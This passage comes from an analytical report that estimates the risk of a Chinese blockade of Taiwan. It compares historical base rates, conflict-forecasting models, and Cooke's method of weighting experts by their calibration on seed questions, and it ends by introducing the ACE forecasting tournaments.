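Counting the 1958 blockade of Kinmen as one event raises the Jeffreys estimate to 1.5/76, or 2.0% a year, three times the figure for the main island alone. The five-year risk becomes 9.5%. One argument for including it is that China showed a willingness to use force to cut off an island that Taiwan's government held. But Kinmen lies within artillery range of the mainland, and blockading it today would not interrupt the chip supply. An analyst who is unsure whether to include it can count it as half an event, which gives 1/76, or 1.3% a year.

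Shortening the period has a larger effect. According to von Sydow, Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich stated categorically in a 2016 study that China was still unable to blockade Taiwan. If so, only the nine years from 2017 to 2025 count as years at risk. Jeffreys then gives 5.6% a year and Laplace 9.1%, or 25% and 38% over five years. With so short a record, holding the rate constant overstates the risk somewhat. Averaging over all the rates that the nine years allow gives five-year risks of 20% and 33%. A blockade looks about eight times as likely on this reading of history as on the first, even though both count the same events.

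Another approach is to count crises, which are more common than blockades, and estimate how often they lead to one. Most histories list four crises, in 1954–55, 1958, 1995–96 and 2022. The Jeffreys estimate of their frequency is 4.5/76, or 5.9% a year. None of the four led to a blockade of the main island, so Laplace's rule puts the chance for the next crisis at 1/6. Multiplying the two gives 1.0% a year, which is between the two estimates for the main island. If a crisis begins, forecasters can also use the 1/6 on its own as the chance that it leads to a blockade.

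### Classes from other countries' conflicts

The Taiwan record is one pair of governments over 76 years. To get more events, analysts turn to datasets that cover the whole world.

The largest is the list of Militarized Interstate Disputes, which goes back to 1816. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) defines such a dispute as the threat, display or use of force, short of war, by one state against another's government, forces, property or territory. A naval drill meant as a threat can therefore count as much as an exchange of fire. The paper also tests whether the gaps between conflicts follow a power law, in which case bursts of conflict would be separated by very long lulls. Both formulas above assume instead that the risk is the same every year.

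The International Crisis Behavior project lists crises since 1918 in which leaders saw a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. It includes a 1962 crisis in the Taiwan Strait that many histories omit, when Beijing feared a Nationalist landing. The Issue Correlates of War dataset records territorial claims whether or not anyone fought over them. A list of disputes alone omits the claims that stayed peaceful, so a rate of conflict computed from it is too high.

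A public statistical estimate for Taiwan did exist, although von Sydow knew of none. *Predicting global conflicts* (The Strategist, October 2021) presented a model that an investment firm had built from 160 years of data on Militarized Interstate Disputes. It put the chance of a low-intensity conflict between China and Taiwan within ten years at 75%, and the chance of outright war at 11%. These are equivalent to annual hazards of 13% and 1.2%, and the figure for war is close to the Laplace's rule estimate for a blockade. Some of the model's other results are odd. It rated war between China and India (22%) twice as likely as war between China and Taiwan, and war between China and the United States (12%) slightly more likely, although analysts generally see Taiwan as the most likely cause of a war between those two powers. The article does not report how accurate the model had been on past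 conflicts.

Simple counts can also draw on foreign cases. The most similar are other nations that the Cold War divided between rival governments. North Korea invaded the South in 1950, and the two Vietnams fought from the late 1950s, while the two Germanys never went to war. Together with China and Taiwan, these pairs had two wars in about 200 years at risk, which gives (2 + 0.5)/200, or 1.3% a year. With so few cases, adding the two Yemens, which fought in 1972 and 1979 and united in 1990, raises the rate by more than half, to 2.0%.

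All naval blockades form a much broader class. A rough list from 1946 to 2025 has about a dozen, including those of North Korea in 1950, Cuba in 1962, East Pakistan in 1971, Iraq in 1990, Lebanon in 2006, Yemen in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022. If about 50 pairs of hostile governments could have blockaded one another at any time (an assumed figure, since datasets define rivalry in different ways), the period contains 4,000 pair-years, and the rate is about 0.3% a year for each pair. Most of these blockades were part of an existing war. Cuba is one of the few that started in peacetime and ended without a war, so there is little historical support for treating a blockade as a separate and milder risk than war.

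| Reference class | Events | Years at risk | Annual (Jeffreys) | Annual (Laplace) | Five years (Jeffreys) | Five years (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval blockade by any rival, 1946–2025 | about 12 | about 4,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Blockade of Taiwan's main island, 1950–2025 | 0 | 76 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| War between halves of a divided nation | 2 | about 200 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
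| Blockade of any island Taiwan holds, 1950–2025 | 1 | 76 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 12% |
| Blockade of main island, 2017–2025 | 0 | 9 | 5.6% | 9.1% | 25% | 38% |
| Major crisis in the strait, 1950–2025 | 4 | 76 | 5.9% | 6.4% | 26% | 28% |

The five-year risk ranges from 1.6% to 38%, excluding the last row, which counts crises rather than blockades or wars. The choice between Laplace and Jeffreys at most doubles an estimate, while the choice of reference class changes it more than fifteenfold. Most of that spread comes from the nine-year row, which depends on a single judgement about when China became able to blockade Taiwan. The other classes all give estimates between 1.6% and 12%.

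### Statistical models of conflict

A statistical model can compare each country with thousands of past cases at once, rather than with a single reference class, and estimate which similarities predicted violence. The best-known public system is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run. Its inputs include past violence, economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, it estimates the expected number of deaths in each month up to three years ahead and the probability that deaths will pass given thresholds. It covers countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares of land about 55 km across.

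VIEWS does fairly well at what it was designed to predict. According to PRIO (2025), it identified seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. All ten countries at the top of its forecast for 2026, from Ukraine to Burkina Faso, already had armed conflicts. Wars tend to continue, so repeating the previous year's list would also get some of the countries right.

*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares the 2020 version of VIEWS with a rule that assumes no change, using the African grid squares over 36 months. Given one square and month with fighting between a government and an armed group, and another without, VIEWS ranks the violent one higher 92% of the time, against 62% for the no-change rule. On average precision, which measures how many of the places flagged as dangerous do see fighting, VIEWS scores 0.27 and the rule 0.13, while random guessing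 would score about 0.005. On the Brier score, where lower is better, VIEWS scores 0.005 and the rule 0.007. The Brier score barely reflects how well VIEWS ranks places by danger, because only about 0.5% of the cases involved violence and a forecaster who said 0% every time would also have scored about 0.005.

Its estimates of the number of deaths are much less reliable. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) tested VIEWS on 191 countries from August 2024 to July 2025. Its typical error, on a measure that gives large misses extra weight, was 282 deaths per country for forecasts one month ahead, 726 for three months and 505 for twelve. The paper promotes a rival model, which had smaller errors however far ahead the forecast looked. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which also favours a rival model, examines the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths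 in each of 19 grid squares there, but only seven squares had that many. Its forecast map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's.

That reliance on recent violence is the main reason such models are of little use for Taiwan. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, which sets out the rules of a contest between conflict models, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) note that even sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. Most entries in an earlier contest did worse than a forecast of no change. The new contest's training data began in 1990, and no two great powers have fought a war since then, so models have no example of one to learn from. *DynAttn* also found a large group of countries for which its 123 predictors had almost no predictive value.

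Two of the contest's benchmarks illustrate the reference class problem. One draws its forecast at random from every country's record over the past 20 years. Hegre and colleagues expect it to be well calibrated for the world as a whole but very poor for any particular country. Since 87% of all country-months have no deaths, it would give Taiwan roughly a 13% chance of battle deaths every month. The other benchmark uses only the country's own past 12 months, so its forecast for Taiwan is zero.

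Another problem is that VIEWS forecasts deaths, and a blockade that everyone obeyed might kill nobody. An average can also hide the danger that matters most, a small chance of a very large war. An expected toll of 1,000 deaths could describe a small war that is nearly certain or a 1% chance of a war that kills 100,000. The contest therefore asked for the full range of possible tolls with their probabilities.

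Other researchers have tried to predict wars between states. *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (2007) reported that no statistical model had predicted an international conflict with a probability above 0.5. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) described a model based on news reports, which become more frequent as tensions rise. It could predict the start of a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence. Forecasters could use a similar model to detect an approaching blockade, but it would be of little help in 2026 for estimating the risk in 2031, because the relevant news reports do not exist yet.

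### Adjusting for what has changed

Von Sydow notes the possible objection that a war over Taiwan would be too unprecedented to forecast from historical data. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, La Vie des idées, a French journal of ideas, similarly complained that conflict databases had recorded little of the growing tension between Russia and NATO and cannot account for singular events that change the situation.

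China's growing strength makes the objection more specific. Jared McKinney of the US Air War College says Beijing has not tried to invade both because it could not and because it did not want to. The quiet years are good evidence of restraint to the extent that China did not want to invade, but to the extent that it could not, they don't help predict what it will do now that it can. An analyst who is unsure how much each reason mattered can give the earlier years less weight. If each year up to 2016 counts as a quarter of a year, the record shrinks from 76 years to 67 × 0.25 + 9, or about 26, and the Jeffreys estimate becomes 0.5/26, or 1.9% a year.

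Despite these limits, the base rate is still useful. Forecasters who discard it need another starting point, and they usually use an impression formed by recent news. Calling an event unprecedented does not establish whether its probability is 1% or 30%. Other people can check a base rate, and forecasters can then adjust it explicitly for what it leaves out.

The usual tool is the likelihood ratio. For each new piece of evidence, the forecaster asks how probable it would be if a blockade were coming, and how probable if none were. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio, and

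new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability that it does not happen.

The Laplace estimate of 6.2% over five years is equivalent to odds of 0.062/0.938 = 0.066. McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, an essay on an online forum, list China's visible preparations: large landing barges, stockpiles of minerals and other resources, and rehearsed attacks on copies of real buildings in Taiwan. Suppose the chance of seeing such preparations is 90% if China is going to impose a blockade within five years, and 30% if it isn't. The second figure is as high as 30% because China would also want these preparations to threaten Taiwan or keep its options open. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.3 = 3.

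The anti-corruption purge of China's military leadership, by contrast, is evidence against a blockade. It might have a 20% chance of occurring if a blockade were coming and 30% if not, a ratio of 0.67. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 0.67 = 2. The odds rise to 0.132 and the probability to 12%, or about 2.5% a year.

These likelihoods are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. A combined likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the risk at 6%, and a ratio of 5 would raise it to 25%. But writing the likelihoods down lets a critic dispute a specific number. Someone who thinks China would build landing barges in any case can replace the 30% with 80%, and the barges would then barely change the estimate.

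PRIO's *Conflict trends*, published in 2026, reports that the number of armed conflicts between states doubled from four in 2024 to eight in 2025. These two years of data support only a small increase in the estimated risk for Taiwan, because a four followed by an eight would be unremarkable even if the average had held steady at six a year.

Whether to adjust a base rate up or down also depends on the event being estimated. The Stimson Center's *Rethinking the Threat* (2025) argues that an invasion is highly unlikely, partly because Taiwan's terrain would make a quick victory difficult and partly because Chinese doctrine strongly prefers measures short of war. But that preference could raise the odds of a quarantine, or even of a blockade if Beijing regarded one as short of war.

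Forecasters can also count the same fact twice when they adjust an estimate. McGuire and Ottinger warn that forecasts starting from base rates risk leaving dangers out, while forecasts built from detailed scenarios risk counting them more than once. A single estimate can contain both errors. A forecaster who discards every year before 2017 because China was too weak gets a Jeffreys estimate of 25% over five years, which already allows for China's new strength. Multiplying those odds by 3 because of China's military preparations would raise the estimate to 50%, but much of the increase would come from counting the same build-up again.

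## Asking experts and weighting them by their calibration

To adjust a base rate for new evidence, a forecaster must judge how likely that evidence would be if a blockade were coming and if it were not. Specialists on China may judge this better than outsiders, but they disagree, and the Taiwan surveys described earlier weighted all respondents equally. Structured expert judgement is a family of procedures for asking experts for numerical estimates and combining them. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the best-known version in the late 1980s. It gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions.

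### From recruitment to a final number

Barons and Aspinall (2019), in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, asked experts how much food prices would rise by June 2020 if Britain left the European Union with a trade deal and if it left without one. The question resembles one about Taiwan because both concern the effects of a political event with no close precedent.

Recruitment took three attempts. The organisers invited 43 people, but only six could spare three days for a workshop. They postponed it and sent 67 more invitations, and again only six could come. After a third round of 81 invitations, they settled for six outsiders and added academic colleagues. Two outsiders then withdrew, and the final panel had ten members, within the 8 to 15 that the literature recommends. Barons and Aspinall argue that a range of backgrounds matters more than a large panel.

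At the workshop in July 2018, the experts first discussed the questions and rewrote several that were ambiguous. A facilitator then gave them seed questions about past changes in food prices. For each of ten kinds of food, every expert privately wrote down the lowest and highest plausible price changes and then a best estimate under each scenario. The analysts treated these as the expert's 5%, 95% and 50% quantiles, where the 5% quantile is the value that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below. The analysts then weighted the experts by their answers to the seed questions and combined the results. The median forecast was a rise of 6% with a deal and 22.5% without one, with 90% intervals of −3% to 17% and 1% to 52%.

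Nobody can check forecasts that assumed Britain would leave the European Union on 29 March 2019, because it left in January 2020 and kept its existing trading arrangements until the end of that year. Forecasts of how a Taiwan blockade would affect chip supplies also can't be tested unless a blockade happens.

The wording of the questions also affects the answers. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) reviews the known biases and adds small experiments from training courses. In one, participants said how long they would allow for a taxi ride to Heathrow airport. The average was about 90 minutes, whether the first question asked for a time they were 95% confident of or one they were "almost sure" of. If people cannot tell these apart, an analyst who treats a "highest plausible" value as a 95% quantile is taking a risk. Experts also tend to give intervals that are too narrow. In some studies,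 as few as 65% of their 95% intervals contained the true answer.

In another of the experiments, participants gave probabilities for the number of medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. On average, they gave "less than 60" a probability of 7.7% when it was a single category and a total of 10.4% when the form split it into two. The sample was small, but earlier research found the same tendency to spread probability across whatever categories a form offers. A survey that asks separately about a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion may therefore produce a higher total than one that asks about any Chinese use of force.

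### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Either a formula or the experts as a group can combine the individual answers into one. The common procedures differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other.

In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, experts answer anonymously and often never meet. They see a summary of the other answers and the reasons for them, then revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity stops a senior or forceful member from dominating, but it also limits debate.

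In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts meet to make a joint estimate. After training and a practice question, they declare their interests and review the evidence. Each expert privately gives a minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each set of answers and shows the curves to the group, which then has to agree on a single curve. To make agreement easier, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* warns that a group seeking consensus may become overconfident.

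The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines the two approaches. Experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then revise them privately. A formula then combines the revised estimates. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* tested the protocol on forecasts of geopolitical events. Discussion made the experts' estimates somewhat less independent, but the gain in the group's accuracy made up for it.

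*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared Cooke's method, SHELF and equal weights on the same questions about a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. But this was a single elicitation on a medical subject.

### How the classical model scores an expert

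Cooke called his method the classical model. Experts answer every question with three quantiles, usually the 5%, 50% and 95%, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and call the shares that actually occur over N seed questions s. The gap between them is

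I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some gap by chance, especially with few questions. The model therefore compares 2N × I(s, p) with a chi-squared distribution, which describes how large such gaps tend to be by chance alone. The distribution has three degrees of freedom because the fourth share follows from the other three. The calibration score is the p-value of this comparison, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large. A score near 1 means the answers fit the expert's stated probabilities well, and a score near 0 means the probabilities were almost certainly wrong.

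Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For expert A, the true answers fall (1, 4, 5, 0) across the four bins, so the gap is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.075

Multiplying the gap by 2N = 20 gives a statistic of 1.5, and the calibration score is 0.68. For expert B, the true answers are split (3, 3, 2, 2) across the four ranges. Half of them lie outside B's 90% intervals, though only about one in ten should. The gap is 0.531, the statistic is 10.6 and the score is 0.014.

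An expert can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide intervals, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rᵢ is the share of the extended range that bin i occupies, the expert's information on the question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), and the score is the average over all the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives quantiles of 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The true answer affects this score only through the range, so an expert can score highly by giving narrow intervals, even if they miss the true answer.

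An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1. If A and B have equal information scores, only their calibration matters:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| 2N × I(s, p) | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
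| Weight without a cutoff | 98% | 2% |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

Even if B's information score were twice A's, which corresponds roughly to intervals half as wide, B's weight would rise only to 4%. According to *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, calibration scores within one panel generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, while information scores vary much less. The software chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the highest score on the seed questions, scoring that forecast as if it came from one more expert.

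The analyst combines the experts' answers by taking a weighted average of their probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles instead is easier but can produce nonsense. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

### Whether the weighting helps

By 2006, analysts had used the classical model in 45 professional studies, each with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data in 2008 and reported that the weighted combinations did better than equal weights. But they measured this on the same seed questions used to set the weights, which biased the comparison in favor of the weighted combinations.

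Ideally, researchers would compare forecasts of the target questions with what happened, but they rarely learn those answers, so they set the weights with some seed questions and test them on the rest. Robert Clemen, an early critic, removed one seed question at a time from 14 of the studies. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in nine of them, a result that would happen by luck about one time in five. Other researchers found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the test to 40.

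Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that testing by removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. In their example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts fit the record equally well, so the combined forecast is 50%. If a tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the forecast for heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which leaves only 32% for the removed tail. Removing a head likewise leaves only 32% for heads, so the test makes a good combination look bad.

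Their own test used 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions.

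| Test | Data | Weighted combination ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question removed at a time | 14 studies | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke, seed questions split in half | 13 studies, two tests each | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every possible split | 62 studies | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% to set weights | 33 studies | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% to set weights | 49 studies | 42 of 49 |

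The tests overlap, since the 49 studies include the 33. Cooke also took part in three of the five tests. But Eggstaff's group, which also favoured the weights, wrote the code for the later tests. It is the only such code that matches the standard software exactly.

The size of the advantage is less impressive than the number of wins. In the 33 studies, the weighted combination's score (calibration times information) was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on new questions. In the worst study, it scored less than half as high as equal weights. On new questions in the 49 studies, the weighted combinations had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 compared with 0.54), but they won because their intervals were narrower. Narrower intervals may be worth some loss of calibration to someone who needs a usable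 estimate of a volcano's output. Someone estimating the risk of a rare disaster may prefer the wider distribution, because a narrow one can leave out the disaster.

The evidence that some experts are better than others is stronger. Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences within a panel are only luck. For every study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times, which produced imaginary experts with no consistent skill. The real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5% of the shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, when luck alone would have put it there in two or three. Good calibration was still rare, as only 140 of the 530 experts had a calibration score above 0.05.

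Asking for quantiles also improves single-number estimates. In an American study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, and the true number was 200. Combining their distributions and then taking the median gave a figure close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted. Across 570 questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from an equally weighted combination of distributions, and 1.65 times the error from a weighted one. Much of the benefit therefore comes from asking experts how uncertain they are, which does not require seed questions.

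Researchers outside Cooke's circle are more reserved. In *Aggregating predictions from experts*, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) reviewed many ways of combining forecasts, including Cooke's. They found no agreement on which is best and described advanced methods as marginally better than a simple average.

### Too few questions

Ten seed questions give little evidence about one person's calibration. Suppose two of the true answers fall below an expert's 90% intervals, two fall above, and the other six split evenly around the expert's medians. A well-calibrated expert would miss four of ten intervals only about 1% of the time, yet the classical model gives this expert a score of 0.10. No panel of busy specialists will answer enough questions to measure small differences in calibration. According to Williams and colleagues, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe calculated in 2015 that detecting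 a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Ten questions are usually enough to tell the best members of a panel from the worst, because they differ so much, and the shuffling test confirms that these differences are not all luck. Defenders of the method can argue that it does not need to detect smaller differences. But the analyst also has to choose among the better experts, and there the weights can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues set the weights with each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. The researchers conclude that their tests support the weighting method in general but not any particular set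 of weights.

Critics also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which experts do best by stating what they believe. Cooke answers that the full weight, including the cutoff, has this property in the long run. Ten questions are too few to rely on that long-run result, so an expert who understood the scoring might still gain by widening a few intervals. Cooke also sees a flaw in the obvious alternative of adding up Brier scores question by question. An expert who gives every toss of an unknown coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same total after 100 heads in a row as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although the first result shows that the 50% was wrong. The classical model avoids this by scoring all the answers together.

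### When the seed questions share a cause

The chi-squared comparison assumes that the seed questions are independent, so that a surprise on one doesn't change the chance of a surprise on another. In October 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) showed how much this assumption can distort calibration scores. Suppose eight of the questions ask how many terrorist attacks occurred in eight regions in the same year. If violence surged worldwide, the answers may all land in the experts' highest bins. The model would then treat an expert's single mistake as eight separate ones.

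In simulations with moderately related questions, the model scored 10% of perfectly calibrated experts below 0.05 when it used ten seed questions, 26% when it used 30, and 62% when it used 100. Adding more questions of the same kind therefore makes the problem worse, which limits its use as an answer to Bolger and Rowe. If the surprises on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones.

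Calleo's correction estimates a design effect, the factor by which dependence between questions reduces their effective number. With a design effect of 2, twenty questions provide as much evidence as ten independent ones. The simplest version divides the statistic 2N × I(s, p) by the design effect before comparing it with the chi-squared distribution. In the example above, a design effect of 2 would raise A's calibration score from 0.68 to 0.86 and B's from 0.014 to 0.15. Without a cutoff, B's weight would rise from 2% to 15%. The software for the classical model has long had a setting that makes the same adjustment, but analysts had no principled way to choose its value.

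Calleo recalculated the calibration scores of 453 experts in 45 studies to allow for related questions. Originally, 75% of the experts had scored below 0.05. That share would fall to 61% with a design effect of 1.5, and to about half with a design effect of 2. These design effects are assumptions, because most of the studies did not record which questions were related.

Better scores do not necessarily produce better forecasts. In Calleo's simulations, the corrected weights did about as well as the uncorrected ones or slightly worse, because the experts whose old scores were too low were mostly poor forecasters. The simulations also raise doubts about the cutoff. Weights without a cutoff reduced forecast errors by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The usual optimised cutoff put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gave little or no improvement over equal weights.

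If every answer comes out higher than an expert expected, the expert may be biased, or one large surprise may have raised all the answers. No formula can distinguish between these explanations using a single set of answers.

### Conflict and security questions so far

Analysts have seldom used the classical model on conflict. Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies, and their supplement lists one on terrorism, one on geopolitics and one on political violence. A fourth concerned biological weapons, but its questions were medical, about how people respond to different doses. Werner and Ismail applied the model to geopolitical risk for insurers (*Structured Expert Judgement in Adversarial Risk Assessment*, 2021). Werner's *Geopolitical risk assessment* (2018) includes the questions and answers from a March 2017 session in London, where underwriters and terrorism specialists estimated future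 terrorism risk. There appears to be no published elicitation of this kind on a blockade or invasion of Taiwan.

The few results are mixed. The terrorism study had seven experts and ten seed questions. The expert with the best overall score had a calibration score of only 0.02. Combining the experts with equal weights gave a calibration score of 0.06, while using Cooke's weights gave 0.39. In Colson and Cooke's test on new questions, the combination using Cooke's weights still scored a third higher than the equally weighted one.

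In the political violence study, all 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001, and the model gave one of them 98% of the weight. The 21 seed questions covered terrorist attacks, insurgencies and high-casualty conflicts in eight regions over several decades. Calleo estimates that they carried about as much information as 11 independent questions. Correcting for this raises the best expert's score to about 0.05 but leaves the rest of the panel's scores very low. The best expert's corrected score can fall anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10, depending on how the analyst describes the relations between the questions.

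A separate panel on terrorism and conflict had eight experts and 18 seed questions, equivalent to about 13 independent ones. One expert scored 0.08, another scored 0.015, and the rest scored below 0.001. Across the two panels, 22 of 23 experts scored below 0.05, compared with 75% of experts across all 45 studies. The difference is partly because these panels answered about twice as many questions as usual, which makes miscalibration easier to detect. Still, there is no evidence here that specialists in political violence are better calibrated than volcanologists.

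### Putting the Taiwan question to a panel

The classical model scores estimates of quantities, but whether China blockades Taiwan before 2030 has a yes-or-no answer, coded as 0 or 1, so a 5% or 95% quantile has no useful meaning. The analyst can instead treat the annual hazard of a blockade as an unknown quantity and ask experts about that.

Suppose an expert gives quantiles of 0.1%, 1% and 8% for the annual hazard. The probability of a blockade next year is the average of this distribution rather than its median. The classical model's usual assumption is that probability is spread evenly within each bin. With the 10% extension at the top and a floor of zero, the average is

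0.05 × 0.05% + 0.45 × 0.55% + 0.45 × 4.5% + 0.05 × 8.4% = 2.7%

This is almost three times the median. If the analyst spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, the other standard option, the average is 2.2%. A report that gave only the expert's "best estimate" of 1% would therefore understate the risk that the expert's answers imply.

The weights can matter even more. If this expert is A from the earlier example and B's answers average 10% a year, equal weights give a combined hazard of 6.4%. The classical weights of 98% and 2% give 2.8%, and the weights corrected for a design effect of 2 give 3.8%. The differences come entirely from ten seed questions and an assumption about how closely they are related.

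Good seed questions are therefore essential, and for this subject they are scarce. Williams and colleagues pass on the standard advice that they should come from the experts' own field and should preferably concern things that have not happened yet, because experts may remember past events. Wars and blockades supply few such questions. The analyst has to use more common events that seem related:

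| Quantity to estimate | Possible seed question | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual hazard of a blockade | How many Chinese military aircraft will Taiwan report near the island next month? | Tests knowledge of routine activity, not of leaders' decisions |
| Length of a blockade in days | How long did a little-known past blockade last? | Few cases, and a historian may know the answer |
| Share of cargo that a quarantine would stop | How far did traffic at a given port fall during a past strike or closure? | Shipowners may react differently to a threat of force |
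| Loss of chip exports in the first three months | What will Taiwan's chip exports be next month? | Peacetime demand drives the answer |

Given Calleo's results, the questions should also not all depend on one cause. Twelve questions about Chinese flights in successive months would all depend on Beijing's current policy, and could provide only as much information as two or three independent questions. Mixing countries, periods and kinds of quantity would be better, and recording these features would let someone estimate the design effect later. But the more the questions differ from the situation in the Taiwan Strait, the less relevant they are to it.

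Even with perfect seed questions, the largest doubt would be whether experts who do well on them also do better on the target questions. The tests in the 33 and 49 studies show only that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others from the same set, and the answers to target questions almost never become known. Past eruptions are a close match for the future eruptions a volcanologist is asked about, but next month's flight counts, which a China specialist might be tested on, are much less like a decision that Xi Jinping may not have made yet. An expert could forecast routine activity well by assuming that the near future will resemble the recent past, but that assumption would fail in the month a blockade began.

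Such a panel is also hard to run. Cooke and colleagues say the hardest part is finding qualified analysts, who must be comfortable with the statistics and able to explain the method to the experts and to whoever commissioned the study. They also advise against mailing questionnaires to large groups and hoping for replies. Kavanagh's survey on Taiwan was a questionnaire of that kind, so it could not have produced calibration weights without a different design.

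The method is better suited to estimating the consequences of a crisis than its probability. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, used it to estimate how steel moved through the American economy in 2012. They interviewed eight experts and weighted them by their answers to seed questions. One example they give is the share of the country's pig iron that was consumed in Indiana. Chip supply offers many similar questions with checkable answers, such as monthly exports, stocks of chemicals and the time a factory needs to restart after a power cut. An organiser could therefore use two panels. Logistics and semiconductor specialists, weighted by their answers to such questions, would estimate how much production each kind of crisis would stop and for how long. China specialists would estimate the hazard of each kind, and equal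 weights would be safer for them because their seed questions are much weaker.

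## Forecasting tournaments: how they select and combine forecasters

Participants in a forecasting tournament answer hundreds of questions, whereas a panel that uses Cooke's method judges its experts on perhaps ten seed questions. The participants, who need not be specialists, give probabilities for real events such as elections, treaties and military clashes, and revise them as news arrives. The organisers score every forecast once the outcome is known. After a year or so they can tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones fairly well, and they give the skilled ones more weight in a combined forecast.

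### The ACE tournaments

The best-known test of this approach is Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), four yearly tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to recruit forecasters and find the best way to combine their answers. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. The questions included who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012, asked in September 2011, and whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

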